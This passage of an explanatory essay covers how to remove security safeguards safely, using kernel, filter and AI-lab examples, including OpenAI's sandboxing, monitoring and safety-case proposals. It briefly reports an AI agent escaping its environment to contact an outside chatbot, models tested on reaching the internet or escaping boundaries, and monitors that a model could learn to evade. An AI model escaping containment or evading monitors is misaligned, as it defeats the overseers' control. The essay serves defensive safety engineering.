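Even testing every pair can miss a loss. If a third filter caught the same attacks as A and B, removing any two of the three would look harmless. Each combination must also be tested against every kind of attack, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. Attack vector controls help a little. Separate on-off switches for 18 vulnerabilities would allow 262,144 combinations, while the five vectors allow 48 (four are on or off, and cross-thread protection can be off, partial or full).

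A company that has already chosen what to remove can avoid most of this work by testing the exact combination it plans to keep. It should then repeat the leave-one-out tests on the remaining safeguards, because earlier results are valid only for the set in place during those tests. A safeguard that used to be redundant may now be the only one stopping some attack.

The number of attempts also matters. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence for zero successes is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, about 300 attacks a year would succeed against a service that faces 100,000 of them. The tests also measure only the loss of protection against known attacks, however many combinations they cover.

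### Recording what depends on what

Leave-one-out tests also miss components that nobody thinks of as safeguards. The CR3 write that a Linux developer deleted in 2020, for example, wouldn't have appeared on a list of defences to test. A record of the dependency could have prevented the mistake, for example:

```
SWAPGS defence, entry from a program
    needs:       a barrier before the first use of GS
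    provided by: the CR3 write if PTI is on, otherwise a fence
```

A developer who wants to delete a CR3 write can find this entry by searching for the term, but may not think to search. A comment beside the write would be harder to miss. Developers can also put the dependency into a function that decides whether to keep the safeguard on, as the arm64 developers did when they made the kernel check whether KASLR still needed page-table isolation.

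The strongest kind of record is an automated check that stops the work if a protection is missing. In the SWAPGS case, a check could examine each path into the kernel and fail the build if a barrier was missing. This would take far more effort to write than a comment, but it would work even if nobody knew about the dependency.

Such records can only include dependencies that somebody has noticed. The designers of page-table isolation couldn't have recorded that it protects against Meltdown, because they didn't know about that attack. Records also go out of date, and a wrong one may be worse than none if a developer trusts it.

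### Rerunning old attacks

A regression test checks whether a past problem has come back. For a safeguard, this means keeping a working copy of each attack and running it after every change. The glibc developers added such a test when they restored their check for double frees.

Developers who remove a safeguard will probably also delete any tests filed under it, as they would for any discontinued feature. If a test is filed under the attack instead, it stays after the safeguard is gone and checks whether another safeguard stops the attack. If it fails, the removal has taken away protection against that attack.

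Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because an old attack may not work simply because its author tuned it against the old safeguard, while a slightly different one would succeed. Attacks on processors also depend on the exact chip, so a developer has to run them on many machines. In a layered system, the developer should run some of the tests with the other layers off, so that those layers don't hide a loss of protection.

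### Removing a safeguard in stages

Tests use attacks that people have thought of, whereas real traffic can contain others. A company replacing a filter can take advantage of this by keeping the old one for a while:

1. It puts the new filter in front of the old one and leaves both on.
2. It examines everything the old filter still blocks. The new filter has missed all of it, including any harm that nobody had listed as a threat.
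3. It switches the old filter off for a small share of requests, then for a larger share.
4. It keeps the old filter on a small random sample and stays ready to switch it back on everywhere.

The second step can reveal an unsuspected incidental protection. Running both filters saves no money, but the sample in the fourth step is cheap. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and one in a million contains something that only the old filter would catch. If that filter still checks 1% of requests, it will find about one case every ten days, while about 99 others get through.

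It is easier to find out what a safeguard protects against if it leaves a record when it acts. For example, an owner can check how many errors ECC has repaired before turning it off. Page-table isolation keeps no such count, because a program that looks for the kernel finds nothing. A trial period also can't reveal an attack that nobody has invented yet, such as Rowhammer on graphics cards before 2025.

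OpenAI now loosens the confinement of its models in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a new model starts in a sandbox, then goes to employees for practical work and finally to the public, with a safety review required at each step. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls around the model. OpenAI reduces its reliance on the sandbox only after collecting evidence about the protections that will take over.

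OpenAI also resumed its research in stages after the July incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first paused work in which models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. The company then built a more limited way to run code and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume.

### Checking that a security property still holds

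A company can test for the result it wants without knowing which safeguard produces it. For example, if no agent in a sandbox should be able to reach the internet, a tester can attack the sandbox regularly and treat any success as a fault, whatever change caused it.

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident says that security gaps often come from human error, from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone who doesn't realise that a change affects security. The last of these fits the lost CR3 write well. OpenAI therefore recommends having AI agents continually try to break the most important properties of its systems. By November, it had teams of its strongest models trying to reach the live internet, escape their boundaries, or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

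Such a check doesn't require a complete list of dependencies, which is an advantage over the records described above. But somebody still has to state the property, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. The check can also miss the loss of one layer while another still holds. OpenAI wants several independent controls for each objective. To confirm that it still has several, it would have to attack each one with the others disabled.

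It is too early to judge how well this works at OpenAI. In August the company was still developing the automated tests, so the agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September may have escaped from an environment the tests didn't yet cover.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines the results of such tests into one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses how developers of advanced AI could use them to explain why their systems are safe enough.

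The argument that an AI system is safe doesn't have to rest on safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument, one of which is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A company that relies on this argument can remove safeguards without weakening its case, but it would be a mistake to assume the same once it has a more capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake with internet access in its tests.

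On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, a goal the company calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

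The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as the three pillars of OpenAI's proposal. The table below shows how a safety case could use them to state what each one is for. The measures come from the proposal, but their arrangement here is only an illustration.

| Layer | The case relies on it to | This depends on | Evidence |
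|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | make the model unlikely to attempt an escape | training tasks that don't reward cheating | reviews of the training data, and checks on whether the model recognises tests |
| Containment | stop an attempt from reaching the outside world | the security of every service the model can touch, such as an internet cache | attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model saved during training |
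| Monitoring | catch an attempt and pause the run before it does harm | reasoning that the model has not learned to disguise | the share of known misbehaviour that the monitor catches |

Suppose an engineer wants the automated graders that score a model's work during training to read its reasoning too, because this would improve the scores. He isn't touching a safeguard, but OpenAI's guidelines say these graders shouldn't see the reasoning, because the model could then learn to evade the monitor. Before he makes the change, he or a reviewer could see from the third row of the table that it would weaken the monitoring.

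A safety case also makes it easier to assess whether a safeguard can be removed. A reviewer only has to check whether the argument for safety still holds without the safeguard, rather than list everything the safeguard stops. Losing its incidental protections doesn't break the argument if the argument never relied on them. But the argument is unreliable if its list of threats is incomplete. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25, for example, left out programming errors and so gave no reason to keep the interlocks.

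OpenAI's proposal partly guards against this kind of omission. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone from another team must independently assess the risk and write a dissenting report on holes in the argument. The training team must respond, and then senior leaders review the case. Any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. But the dissenter still works for OpenAI and may share its assumptions.

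The guidelines also recommend experiments that leave out or repeat parts of the training, but the purpose is to find the cause of serious incidents after they happen. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of finished models, where a company has more reason to cut the cost of safeguards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the proposal would be enough but thinks fully carrying it out would be a huge improvement on current practice.

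### When removal is worth the risk

A company can sometimes justify removing a safeguard without being able to list everything it stops. Keeping the safeguard uses money and computing that could go toward better protection, and old safeguards make a system harder to understand and change. The company can weigh these drawbacks against the lost protection by asking how large the unknown loss would have to be to change its decision.

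Let K be the yearly saving from removal and H the cost of a serious incident. Let q be the yearly probability of such an incident that removal adds through known threats, and u the probability it adds through threats that nobody has listed. Removal saves more than it is expected to lose if

K > (q + u) × H, or equivalently u < K/H − q.

Help Net Security gives a useful figure for K, which is that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on running its agents and another $2 million on monitoring them. A serious incident would cost $200 million, and tests suggest that removing the monitor would add a 0.4% chance of one each year. A cheaper monitor would cost $0.2 million and leave an added chance of 0.1%. In millions of dollars a year:

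| Choice | Cost of monitoring | Added expected loss from known threats | Total | The choice beats keeping the monitor if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the monitor | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | – |
| Remove it | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| Use the cheaper one | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8% |

All the figures except the 20% are invented, but the pattern is common. Someone who considers only the known threats assumes that u is zero, which makes removing the monitor look much better than keeping it. If u is above 0.6%, or one extra incident in roughly 170 years, removal is a mistake. The cheaper monitor is better than removal even if only the known threats are counted, and it would probably stop some of the unlisted ones too.

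Nobody can measure how much unintended protection a safeguard provides, but some safeguards probably provide more than others. A sandbox, a hardware interlock or a monitor that reads everything an agent does can stop many kinds of harm, whatever their cause. A patch for one bug or a narrowly trained classifier will usually stop little beyond its target. A company should therefore require a much larger saving before removing a broad safeguard than a narrow one.

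The result also depends heavily on H. If an incident would cost $2 billion, the expected loss from known threats alone is four times the saving, so u no longer affects the decision. H should include harm to outsiders, as Hugging Face's losses in July would show, because a company that counts only its own losses will remove too many safeguards. If the harm is irreversible or has no clear upper limit, multiplying a guess at its probability by a guess at its size isn't a sound basis for removing a safeguard.

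Removing a safeguard is reasonable when the system has passed its tests in the exact form the company plans to keep, another safeguard covers the threats the old one was relied on to stop, and the saving leaves a generous margin for u. The arm64 developers nearly met these conditions when they replaced page-table isolation. A small saving can be enough if the safeguard is narrow and easy to restore, but even a large saving may not justify removing a physical barrier that would take months to put back.

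Being able to restore a safeguard helps only if somebody notices that it is needed. A team that plans to remove several safeguards should therefore remove the monitors and error counters last, since they may provide the only sign that an earlier removal was a mistake.
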